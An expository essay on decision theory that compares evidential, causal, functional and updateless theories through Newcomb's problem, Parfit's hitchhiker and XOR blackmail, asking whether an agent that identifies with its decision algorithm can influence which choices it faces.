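# Whether an agent that identifies with its decision algorithm can affect which choices it faces

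## What does it mean to identify with one's decision algorithm?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Rival theories agree about most everyday decisions, but they disagree when someone has predicted what the agent will do, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice somewhere else. Since 2009, a group of researchers, many of them outside academic philosophy, has developed new theories for such cases. An agent's *decision algorithm* is the function from situations to actions that it computes when it decides. These researchers hold that the agent should choose as if it were setting that function's output everywhere that anyone runs or predicts the function.

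People often decide which choices to give an agent by predicting how it will respond. For example, a blackmailer who expects a refusal has little reason to make a threat. An agent that identifies with its decision algorithm therefore seems able to influence which choices it faces. Whether it can is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing the two older theories that the newer ones set out to replace.

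### Two rules for choosing

A decision problem consists of acts, states, payoffs and probabilities. The acts are the agent's options. The states are the ways the rest of the world might be, so far as that matters to the result. Each act in each state yields a payoff, and the agent gives each state a probability. Take a farmer who must decide whether to cover a crop worth $1,000 on a night with a 10% chance of frost. The cover costs $50, and frost kills an uncovered crop. Covering leaves her with $950 in either state. Leaving the crop open gives her $1,000 with probability 0.9 and nothing with probability 0.1, or $900 on average. This average, with each payoff weighted by its probability, is the *expected utility* of the act, and on the standard view she should pick the act for which it is highest. (Dollars stand for utility here and below, so a second thousand is worth as much as the first.)

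The chance of frost is the same whether or not she covers the crop. In other problems the probability of a state seems to shift with the act, and a theorist then has to explain what "the probability of the state if the agent does this" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts the issue in almost those words. Evidential decision theorists (EDT) read the phrase as an ordinary conditional probability:

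EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · u(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state, u(*a*, *s*) is the payoff, and the sum runs over all the states. P(*s* | *a*) is how probable the agent would find *s* on learning that she had done *a*. She picks the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theorists (CDT) put a different probability in the same place:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) · u(*a*, *s*)

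The term do(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the act to *a*, lets everything the act causes change with it, and leaves everything else as it was. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives both rules in nearly this form. A causal theorist thereby accepts that an agent should do what promotes good outcomes, even when doing it is a sign of bad outcomes that the act does not cause (Joyce 2009, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*).

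The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this difference famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in box B if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor can no longer change the contents.

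| | Box B holds $1,000,000 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, the probabilities of the columns change from row to row. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes. The agent would also one-box with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *q*, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever *q* exceeds 50.05%.

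CDT assigns the same probability to box B being full whether the agent takes one box or two, because nothing she does now causes it to have been full or empty. If that probability is *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A friend who could see into box B would tell her to take both no matter what he saw. So the CDT agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor expected her to. She can admit that one-boxers get richer, but reply that the predictor chose to reward people who choose badly and that she did the best she could with the boxes in front of her.

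### One function, several instances

Both rules compare physical acts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent instead treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best.

The change matters because a function, unlike an act, can occur in more than one place, just as many people can work out the same sum. Each physical or simulated running of a decision algorithm is an *instance* of it, and the action it returns for a given situation is its *output*. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that receives all its memories and sensory data as an input X and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S as a subroutine, perhaps at several points. S returns the same output wherever it is called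 with X, so the consequences of returning Y include what happens downstream of all those points. They also include the behaviour of any separately written subroutine that logically must give the same answers as S.

A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy shows what difference this makes. Two agents who reason identically from the same information sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs in the table for Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of one-boxing and the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. The CDT agent reasons, as before, that her choice does not affect her twin's and that defecting pays $1,000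 more whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

The FDT agent reasons that she and her twin are running the same computation. They cannot choose differently, because one function cannot return two answers to the same input. If they both cooperate, she gets $1,000,000, and if they both defect, she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. No signal passes between the rooms, and her twin is not responding to her. She differs from the CDT agent only in what she allows to vary when she imagines choosing otherwise.

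Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. The predictor has an accurate model of the agent's algorithm, which amounts to a twin of the agent, though she may not run the algorithm itself. When the agent imagines her algorithm returning "one-box", she imagines a box that is 99% likely to be full. She again compares an expected $990,000 with an expected $11,000, and she one-boxes.

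Those figures match EDT's, but the smoking lesion problem shows that FDT and EDT are different theories. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Smoking is then evidence of having the lesion, so an agent following the simple version of EDT abstains. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion neither computes nor predicts her decisions, and a different output from her algorithm would not change whether she has it. Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this yields a version of EDT that smokes, but point out that the same version two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

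### Subjunctive dependence

The predictor is related to the agent's choice in a way that the lesion is not. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two events are subjunctively dependent when both would differ if the same algorithm had a different output. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence. Had the buyer in Paris picked a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Subjunctive dependence also comes in degrees. A calculator with an occasional fault still usually shows the correct sum, just as a predictor who errs 1% of the time still usually predicts the algorithm's output.

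In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that common physical causes, such as shared designers, cannot fully explain the correlation between two machines running the same computation. Suppose a calculator on Mars and another on Venus each compute 123 × 456, and an observer knows the exact physical starting state of both. By the usual rules for causal graphs, someone who knows all the causes of two events, neither of which affects the other, should find no remaining correlation between them. Yet if the observer has not done the multiplication, she learns the result on Venus when she sees 56,088 on Mars, because she knew the physical starting states but not the product. Yudkowsky concludes that her causal graph needs a node for the product, with both displays depending on it. In his theory, the agent's own decision computation gets such a node, and the agent reasons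 as if it were setting that node's value.

The argument gives good support for the existence of the node, but weaker support for the claim that an agent should treat the node as something it can set. A causal decision theorist can agree about the calculators, use the same node to forecast what her twin will do, and still insist that when she deliberates, only what happens in her room is up to her.

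Identifying with one's decision algorithm also creates a technical problem. A function necessarily returns the output it does on a given input, so an agent that imagines a different output is imagining something impossible, as if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They consider having the agent ask instead what would happen if it ran a different algorithm, but this doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor modelled the algorithm the agent actually has, so the agent would also have to imagine that this model had behaved like a model of some other algorithm, which is again impossible.

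### Act, disposition or algorithm

"Identifying with" an algorithm is a loose phrase, and it helps to ask what else an agent might take its choice to be about.

One answer is that the agent identifies with her present act. She evaluates that act alone and treats her past, her character and the contents of the boxes as background. Most academic decision theorists work this way, including those who disagree about Newcomb's problem. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes EDT and CDT as two accounts of how choiceworthy an *option* is, one based on what the option is evidence for and the other on what the agent believes it causes. The causal account is more popular among decision theorists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, compared with 39% and 31% of all 1,071 professional philosophers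 in the target group. These figures are only a rough guide to who identifies with an act and who with an algorithm, since a one-boxer who follows EDT is still evaluating an act.

Another answer is that the agent identifies with a lasting disposition, such as being the sort of person who one-boxes. This disposition can causally affect what is in the box, because the predictor studied the agent before filling it. A CDT agent who hears about the problem early enough will pay to bind herself to one-boxing. Causal theorists can therefore agree that the disposition is worth having, but they deny that it makes one-boxing rational at the time of choice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, whereas on the standard view an act can be irrational even if almost everyone who performs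 it ends up with a million dollars. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes keeping the newer theories' recommendations but treating them as cooperation with one's past self, which leaves decision theory proper unchanged.

The abstract algorithm is a stranger thing to identify with, because it does not belong to anyone in particular. The twins show where it comes apart from a disposition. Each twin's disposition sits in her own brain, and if one twin changed hers this minute the other's would stay as it was. If both descend from a single original, a commitment that the original made before the copying would have reached both of them, and talk of commitment could cover the case. But Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two species that arrive at the same decision theory independently. No earlier promise by a member of one species could have touched the other. An agent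 that identifies with the algorithm nevertheless regards the output in both places as its own to settle. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) has the boldest version: "You're all your copies at once." (Which of the many programs that might describe a person is the relevant one is a further difficulty, and the economist Robin Hanson raised it early, in *What Program Are You* (2009).)

This way of thinking developed on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai published his post there on 13 August 2009. Within a week, Yudkowsky summarized what he called timeless decision theory. In his one-sentence version, the agent should choose as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, in every instance and simulation. Yudkowsky (2010) set the theory out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Dai's proposal later became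 known as updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it in terms of a *policy*, a complete rule for what the agent would do on each observation it might make. By this definition, the best agent is the one whose policy is best according to the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Soares, Levinstein, Dai and Yudkowsky thus all favor the algorithm over the act, and the difference between choosing an output and choosing a policy is smaller than the theories' names suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they too would prefer the agent to choose among policies, though this makes no difference to the cases in their paper. They also list earlier philosophers with similar ideas, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. More recently,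 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*.

### From what is in the box to whether there is a box

In Newcomb's problem, the agent has to choose between the same two options whatever her algorithm would return, though its output bears on what box B contains. The twins likewise play their game whether they would cooperate or defect.

Suppose a blackmailer is good at predicting who will pay and writes only to those people. If the agent's algorithm returns "refuse" in response to a letter, the blackmailer foresees this and sends nothing, so the agent never faces the situation in which it would have refused. If the algorithm returns "pay", the letter arrives. Whether the agent faces the choice at all therefore depends on the algorithm's output. An agent that identifies with its algorithm will want to count the letter's absence as a result of refusing,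 just as it counts the million in box B as a result of taking only that box. This raises the question of whether the agent is justified in doing so, and whether it still is after a letter has arrived.

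## How can a choice bear on whether it is ever faced?

A function has a value for every input, including inputs it never receives. So an agent's decision algorithm has an output for a blackmailer's letter even if no letter ever comes, and anyone who understands the algorithm well enough can work out that output beforehand.

The selector is whatever determines whether the agent faces the choice. In the simplest case, it is a person who predicts what the agent would do if she faced the choice, then uses that prediction to decide whether she will. If she does face it, she runs her algorithm on what she sees and does what it returns. Her act and the prediction match through subjunctive dependence, meaning that both depend on what her algorithm returns. An agent who identifies with her algorithm therefore treats whether she faces the choice as one of the results of its output.

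### The value of an output under selection

Let s(*a*) be the probability that the agent ends up in the choice if her algorithm would return *a* there. Let u(*a*) be the payoff of doing *a* in the choice, and *v* the payoff if the choice never arises. The expected utility of returning *a* is then

EU(*a*) = s(*a*) · u(*a*) + (1 − s(*a*)) · *v* = *v* + s(*a*) · (u(*a*) − *v*)

A CDT agent who is already in the choice compares only the values of u(*a*), because nothing she does there causes her to be there. Her ranking can differ from the ranking by EU(*a*). Splitting the difference between two outputs *a* and *b* into two terms shows how:

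EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = s(*a*) · (u(*a*) − u(*b*)) + (s(*a*) − s(*b*)) · (u(*b*) − *v*)

The first term is the difference the CDT agent sees, scaled by how often the choice arises. The second is the effect of selection. It is zero if the selector ignores the output, since s(*a*) and s(*b*) are then equal. It is large when the selector predicts well and facing the choice leaves the agent much better or worse off.

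The formula assumes that *v* does not depend on the output. It also leaves open the meaning of "if her algorithm would return *a*", which differs between the theories. Suppose drivers stop only for hitchhikers in good coats, and people in good coats usually keep their promises. Promise-keepers then get more lifts. But a different output from the hitchhiker's algorithm would not change her coat, so an FDT agent gives s(*a*) the same value whether *a* is keeping her promise or breaking it. She takes selection into account only where it subjunctively depends on her output.

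### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example has become a story of Derek Parfit's. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 when they arrive and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but is very good at telling whether people are lying. The hitchhiker values rescue at $1,000,000. Should the hitchhiker pay when she reaches the city?

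Here the choice is whether to pay on arrival, and the driver is the selector. Set *v*, the payoff of being left in the desert, at zero. Then u(pay) is $999,000 and u(refuse) is $1,000,000. If the driver judges correctly with probability *p*, she rescues a hitchhiker who would pay with probability *p* and one who would refuse with probability 1 − *p*. So

EU(pay) = *p* × $999,000

EU(refuse) = (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

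Paying is the better output when *p* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025, so the driver needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. In the split form, the payer loses $990 on average to the fare and gains $980,000 from selection.

A hitchhiker who follows CDT refuses to pay once she is in the city, since paying then gains her nothing. One who follows EDT also refuses. She already knows she is in the city, so learning that she had paid would tell her only that she had lost $1,000. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. The driver can read the hitchhiker's face instead of modeling her whole algorithm, because the hitchhiker has already predicted that she will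 refuse.

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would bind herself in advance if she could, and at these odds she would pay up to $979,010 to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do the act predictably without having been bound. They acknowledge that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that binding oneself can be rational even when doing the act unbound is not. The arithmetic does not settle the disagreement, since a causal theorist can accept every figure.

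### The formal rules

CDT and FDT both work from a probability distribution together with a graph of what depends on what. In a CDT agent's graph the arrows stand for causation, and she chooses the act *a* that maximizes

E[U | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*]

where E is the expected value, U is her payoff and *x* is what she has observed. An FDT agent's graph also has a node for her algorithm's output on the input *x*, and she chooses the *a* that maximizes

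E[U | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)]

The FDT(*x*) inside the brackets is that node, which she can use without yet knowing its value. (A model that contains a node for the output of the very procedure that consults it may look viciously circular, but a theorem of Stephen Kleene's on self-reference shows how to build one.)

The FDT agent sets an output instead of an act, but the different way she treats her observation matters more for selection. Under the CDT rule, the agent conditions on *x*, so *x* has happened in every scenario she considers. The FDT rule uses *x* only to determine which node she sets, so *x* never occurs in some of the scenarios that follow from her algorithm returning *a* on input *x*. When the hitchhiker in the city imagines refusing, she sets the node for her output on arrival to "refuse". This changes the driver's judgement, and nearly all the probability moves to scenarios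 in which she is still in the desert. The selection formula is this rule written out for a single choice, where s(*a*) is the probability that *x* occurs given do(FDT(*x*) = *a*).

UDT deals with all the possible observations at once. The agent finds the policy π that maximizes

E[U | do(policy = π)]

using the beliefs she held before observing anything, then looks at what she has in fact observed and does what π assigns to it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe this as one of two separate ideas in Dai's proposal, the other being that the agent sets the output of an algorithm. They also give a simple argument for choosing policies. An agent who chooses a whole policy can always pick the one that an agent who conditions on her observations would end up following, whereas the second agent cannot always follow the policy the first would pick. By the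 standard of prior expected utility, then, choosing among policies never does worse. A critic will ask why that standard should still govern an agent who has since learned something, and the argument takes this for granted.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether box B is full before choosing. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The contents don't depend on what the agent would do on seeing box B empty.

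CDT and EDT agents both take both boxes when they see the million, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The EDT agent takes only one box in the original problem, where the contents are hidden, but when she can already see them, her choice gives her no further evidence about them. She would pay not to see the contents before choosing.

For the FDT agent, the choice is what to do in front of a full box. If it never arises, she finds box B empty and takes the $1,000 from box A, so *v* is $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor,

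EU(one box) = $1,000 + 0.99 × $999,000 = $990,010

EU(both boxes) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

The gains over *v* are $999,000 and $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case, and the threshold for *p* is again about 0.50025. Leaving box A behind corresponds to paying the fare, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people respond differently because one story makes the abandoned money vivid, while the other makes the death in the desert vivid and has the hitchhiker betray someone who saved her life by refusing to pay. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This conclusion equally weakens the intuition in favour of taking both boxes and the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, which many people may hold because they think promises bind.

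When the FDT agent sees the million and imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a scenario in which she very probably sees an empty box. She knows what is in front of her, but she is comparing two possible outputs of the procedure she is now running. If the output is to take both boxes, then the predictor, which ran or modelled that procedure, very probably left box B empty.

In other versions of the problem, the predictor might fill box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it *empty*, and so get nothing. The prior expected payoffs of the four possible policies, again at 99% accuracy, show how much the predictor's rule matters.

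| Policy | Predictor considers the response to a full box | Predictor considers the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| One box either way | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes either way | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |

The best policies under the two rules are exact opposites. Under the full-box rule, the agent wants to face the choice, and she gives up $1,000 nearly every time to do so. Under the empty-box rule, she wants to avoid it. She is ready to give up $1,000 in front of an empty box so that she will seldom see one, and she has to do this about once in a hundred times. Refusing to pay a blackmailer is a case of this second kind. In the formula, raising s(*a*) helps when u(*a*) is above *v* and hurts when it is below. As s(*a*) approaches zero, u(*a*) drops out of the calculation,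 so with a perfect predictor it would not matter how bad the act is.

A looser version, common in the literature, has the predictor fill box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take one box, without specifying which observation the agent is responding to. This version can be inconsistent. If an agent takes both boxes when box B is full and one when it is empty, every prediction will be wrong, so no predictor of that agent could be accurate. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, attribute this to a circular dependence, in which the decision depends on the contents of the box, the contents on the prediction, and the prediction on the decision. Christopher Meacham avoids the inconsistency by barring agents from such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to make every accurate prediction depend on the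 agent's policy, which includes her response to any one particular observation. The hitchhiker's driver already satisfies this condition, because she predicts how the hitchhiker will respond to arriving in the city.

### Two properties that FDT combines

FDT differs from CDT in what the agent sets and in how she treats her observations. To find out which difference gives her influence over selection, we can separate them with the *mechanised* causal graphs that MacDermott and colleagues use. These graphs have the usual nodes for events, such as the prediction, the decision and the payoff, and each event has a second node for the rule that fixes how it responds to its inputs. The decision's rule node is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the predictor's rule for predicting. This arrow replaces the vague "predisposition" that older diagrams used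 to connect the choice with the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues use these graphs to sort theories along two axes. A theory is *evidential* if the agent conditions on what she chooses, *causal* if she intervenes on it in a model of physical causes, and *functional* if she intervenes in a model where changing one instance of an algorithm changes the others. Separately, a theory is *updateful* if the agent chooses a decision and conditions on her observations, and *updateless* if she chooses a policy without conditioning on them. The combinations give six theories, which behave as follows.

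| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes (full-box rule) | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent case, all three updateless theories leave box A behind and all three updateful ones take it, whether or not the theory is functional. An updateful FDT agent accepts that her choice bears on other instances of her algorithm, but she has conditioned on seeing a full box, so the box stays full whatever she imagines doing. Updateless CDT leaves box A behind, relying only on physical causation. The predictor studied the agent's policy, so a different policy would have caused a different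 prediction.

Updatelessness requires the agent both to evaluate policies rather than single acts and to stop conditioning on what she has seen. Choosing a policy while holding the observation fixed would not help, because she would then count the million as there under every policy.

The functional part can still matter, though. In the twin's case the updateless CDT agent still defects, because her policy does not cause her twin's. A selector's forecast can likewise be causally independent of the agent's policy. Suppose the hitchhiker is a machine, and the driver forecasts its behaviour by running a copy of the program it had when it left the factory. If the machine now adopts a policy of paying, that does not physically alter the copy. Soares and Fallenstein construct a case of this kind, in which an extortionist has obtained an AI system's original source code. They show that a CDT agent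 would not protect itself even if it could rewrite its own decision rule beforehand, because it would regard the copy's behaviour as independent of its own. Only an agent that sees that the copy will reach the same conclusion as it does has a reason to make the change.

An agent who observes that she is in the choice needs to be updateless to count selection among the results of her output. She also needs to be functional, but only when the selector's forecast depends on something that her own policy does not physically affect. Whether it is reasonable to be updateless about something one can plainly see is a separate question, and it is the one on which most critics object most strongly.

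### Supposing what cannot be true

The functional part also brings back the problem of impossible suppositions. If an FDT hitchhiker's algorithm in fact returns "pay", then to find s(refuse) she has to suppose that it returns something else. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. The selection formula can't be evaluated without those probabilities.

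Schwarz gives several reasons to doubt that it is easy to say what would follow if a function returned an output that it doesn't in fact return. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if the function returned "refuse", the driver would leave the hitchhiker in the desert and would also take her to the city for free.

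Soares and Fallenstein had already encountered a formal version of this problem. In their "proof-based" UDT, the agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she searches the available policies for one where ordinary arithmetic proves that if her algorithm selects that policy, the outcome follows. She adopts the first such policy she finds. In the hitchhiker case with a perfect driver, no policy provably leads to a free rescue, so she moves on to rescue at the price of the fare, finds a proof that paying leads to it, and pays. The problem arises when the same test is applied to a trivial program that always returns "Low" and has "Medium" and "High" as its other options. Arithmetic proves that the program does not return "Medium". It therefore also proves that if the program did, the best possible outcome would follow, so the test can pick "Medium" as the best policy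 for the wrong reason.

The damage is limited when the agent applies the procedure to itself. Suppose it could be proved in arithmetic that the procedure would not select some policy. The procedure would then find a proof that this policy leads to the best outcome, and would select it, which is a contradiction. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen concluded that if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the procedure won't select a given policy. But this result applies only where the agent can prove what each policy leads to, which excludes even a driver who errs one time in a hundred. The procedure also requires an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, so it defines the best policy but nobody could run it.

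Another of Schwarz's worries is how far the supposition should spread. If FDT returned "refuse" for the hitchhiker, it might well no longer return "one box" in front of a full box, because the two problems have the same structure. If the agent lets her other outputs change too, she may choose an act in one problem because of its benefits in another. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent, since she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something it rules out.

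Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians readily reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. The comparison fits an agent who is still deliberating and does not yet know what her algorithm returns. It is weaker for an agent who has worked through the problem before and is nearly certain that she pays. She has to suppose that she does not pay, which she has good reason to think impossible, and mathematicians usually make that kind of supposition in order to derive a contradiction.

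The most developed reply comes from Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He considers himself a causal decision theorist and defends FDT only against this one charge. His version of the rule uses *imaging*, a way of supposing something that causal theorists already use. To condition on a proposition is to discard the possible worlds in which it is false and scale up the rest. To image on it is to move the probability of each of those worlds to the worlds most like it in which the proposition is true. Writing P(*w* ‖ A) for the probability of world *w* after imaging on A, the value of an action *a* is

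Σ P(*w* ‖ the algorithm's output is *a*) · u(*a*, *w*)

A CDT agent uses the same sum but images on the proposition that she *does* *a*. When an agent's algorithm can affect which choices she faces, u(*a*, *w*) has to mean the payoff in *w* of having an algorithm that returns *a*, because in many of these worlds she never gets to do *a*. Schwarz notes that an FDT agent may therefore judge an act entirely by situations in which she does not perform it, so he doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's formal foundations for CDT carry over to FDT.

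Kocurek then observes that "the agent's algorithm" can be read in two ways. If a woman lives at number 10, the number on her door might have been 12, although the number 10 could not have been 12. Likewise, the function she runs could not return anything else, but she could have run a function that does. On the second reading, the supposition that her algorithm returns "refuse" is an ordinary one about how she might have been. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use this kind of supposition. They answered a similar suggestion by saying that the predictor modelled the algorithm the agent actually has. But if she had been a different sort of agent when the driver looked her over, the driver would have seen a different algorithm.

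According to Kocurek, an agent can avoid the impossible supposition unless she is certain that she would be running this very function whatever it returned. Few people know their own decision-making that well. An artificial agent with access to its source code might, and Yudkowsky and Soares write as if their agents are sure they follow FDT.

For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's own symbols mean. A theorist can state the laws of probability in ordinary logic and use separate symbols for the agent's thoughts, which the supposition can reinterpret. The agent may then give probability 1 to a sentence that has the form of a contradiction in her own language, while her probabilities, as the theorist describes them, still obey all the usual laws. This answers the worry about coherence but does not yet determine which probabilities she should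 assign, because she still has to decide which reinterpretations are reasonable. Kocurek grants that this varies with context and that he has no complete theory of it. MacDermott and colleagues regard the same gap as a problem about evidence, because a CDT agent could in principle learn by experiment what her acts cause, but nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would learn what her algorithm's output affects.

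How much of this applies to selection depends on how the selector makes its forecast. A driver who studies the hitchhiker, or a predictor who studies the person in front of the boxes, would have made a different forecast if that person had been a different sort of agent. The hitchhiker can estimate s(refuse) from how the driver has treated other people who would refuse. The case of a copied program is not much harder, provided the agent supposes that she had been different before anyone made the copy. But a selector might forecast her by watching an unrelated agent that had arrived at the same function independently. That agent would have behaved the same way even if she had been different. To connect her output with the other agent's behaviour, she has to suppose that the function itself returned something else, and no one has yet explained where the probabilities for that supposition come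 from.

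## What does the choice change: the situation, the payoff or the facts behind them?

An agent whose output affects which choices she faces can sometimes use that influence to do better. The hitchhiker who would pay gets a lift because of it, and the lift saves her life. In other cases, an agent's output may change when she faces a choice without changing anything she cares about. Her output may also make a large difference to her without affecting whether she faces the choice.

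### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case of the useless kind, and Soares and Levinstein give a simpler version called "XOR blackmail", where XOR means "exactly one of the two". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do on reading a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: that her house has termites, or that she will pay him $1,000 on reading it. He explains this in the letter. The letter arrives, and she must decide whether to pay.

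Suppose the predictor never errs and the chance of termites is 1%.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Refusing is $990 cheaper. (Soares and Levinstein's own formula charges the payer $1,000 even when she has termites, which would make her cost $11,000, but in that case she never gets the letter.)

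An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is much better news than refusing. She knows that if she pays, the house is sound and she loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, it is infested and she loses $1,000,000. Her inference is correct, since no payer who receives the letter has termites. But payers have termites just as often as refusers do; the predictor doesn't send them the letter when they have termites.

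The same agent would have seen this before any letter came. Learning then that she was a payer would have given her no evidence about termites, so she would have spent up to $990 to bind herself to refuse. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the sums are large enough to make the exploitation obvious. A share-trading program estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor asks it for $100 million. Refusing costs $600,000 on average, while paying costs $100.2 million because the program hands over the money in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal.

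The tickle defence does not help here because the termites, unlike the smoking lesion, do not influence the agent's inclinations. Her act and the termites are correlated only because the predictor made the letter depend on both the termites and his forecast of the act itself.

A CDT agent refuses because paying does not get rid of termites. An FDT agent accepts that her output affects whether the letter comes, but she also refuses, because the chance of termites is 1% in both rows of the table. If she first supposed that her algorithm returned "pay" and then took into account that she had the letter, she would infer that the house was sound, and she would pay as the EDT agent does. She avoids this because the FDT rule uses the letter only to identify which output she is setting.

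In LessWrong's *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling this blackmail, since the predictor threatens nothing. His version of the letter includes the remark that the predictor did not put the termites there, and the case depends on it. If the predictor infested the houses of people he expected to refuse to pay, the presence of termites would depend on the homeowner's output, as the million in box B does, and paying would be the better policy.

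### Background facts

David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain why one-boxing need not involve managing the news. They divide each state into factors *K* that the agent's act does not influence and factors that it does. An EDT agent manages the news by letting the probability of *K* vary with her act. CDT and FDT agents both hold that probability fixed, but for an FDT agent *K* includes only factors that the output of her decision procedure does not influence. The contents of box B are therefore part of *K* for the CDT agent but not for the FDT agent, while the termites are part of *K* for both.

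We can call the factors in an FDT agent's *K* the *background facts*. Writing *f* for a way they might be, and letting everything else in the selection formula vary with both the facts and the output, gives

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*f*) · [s(*a*, *f*) · u(*a*, *f*) + (1 − s(*a*, *f*)) · v(*a*, *f*)]

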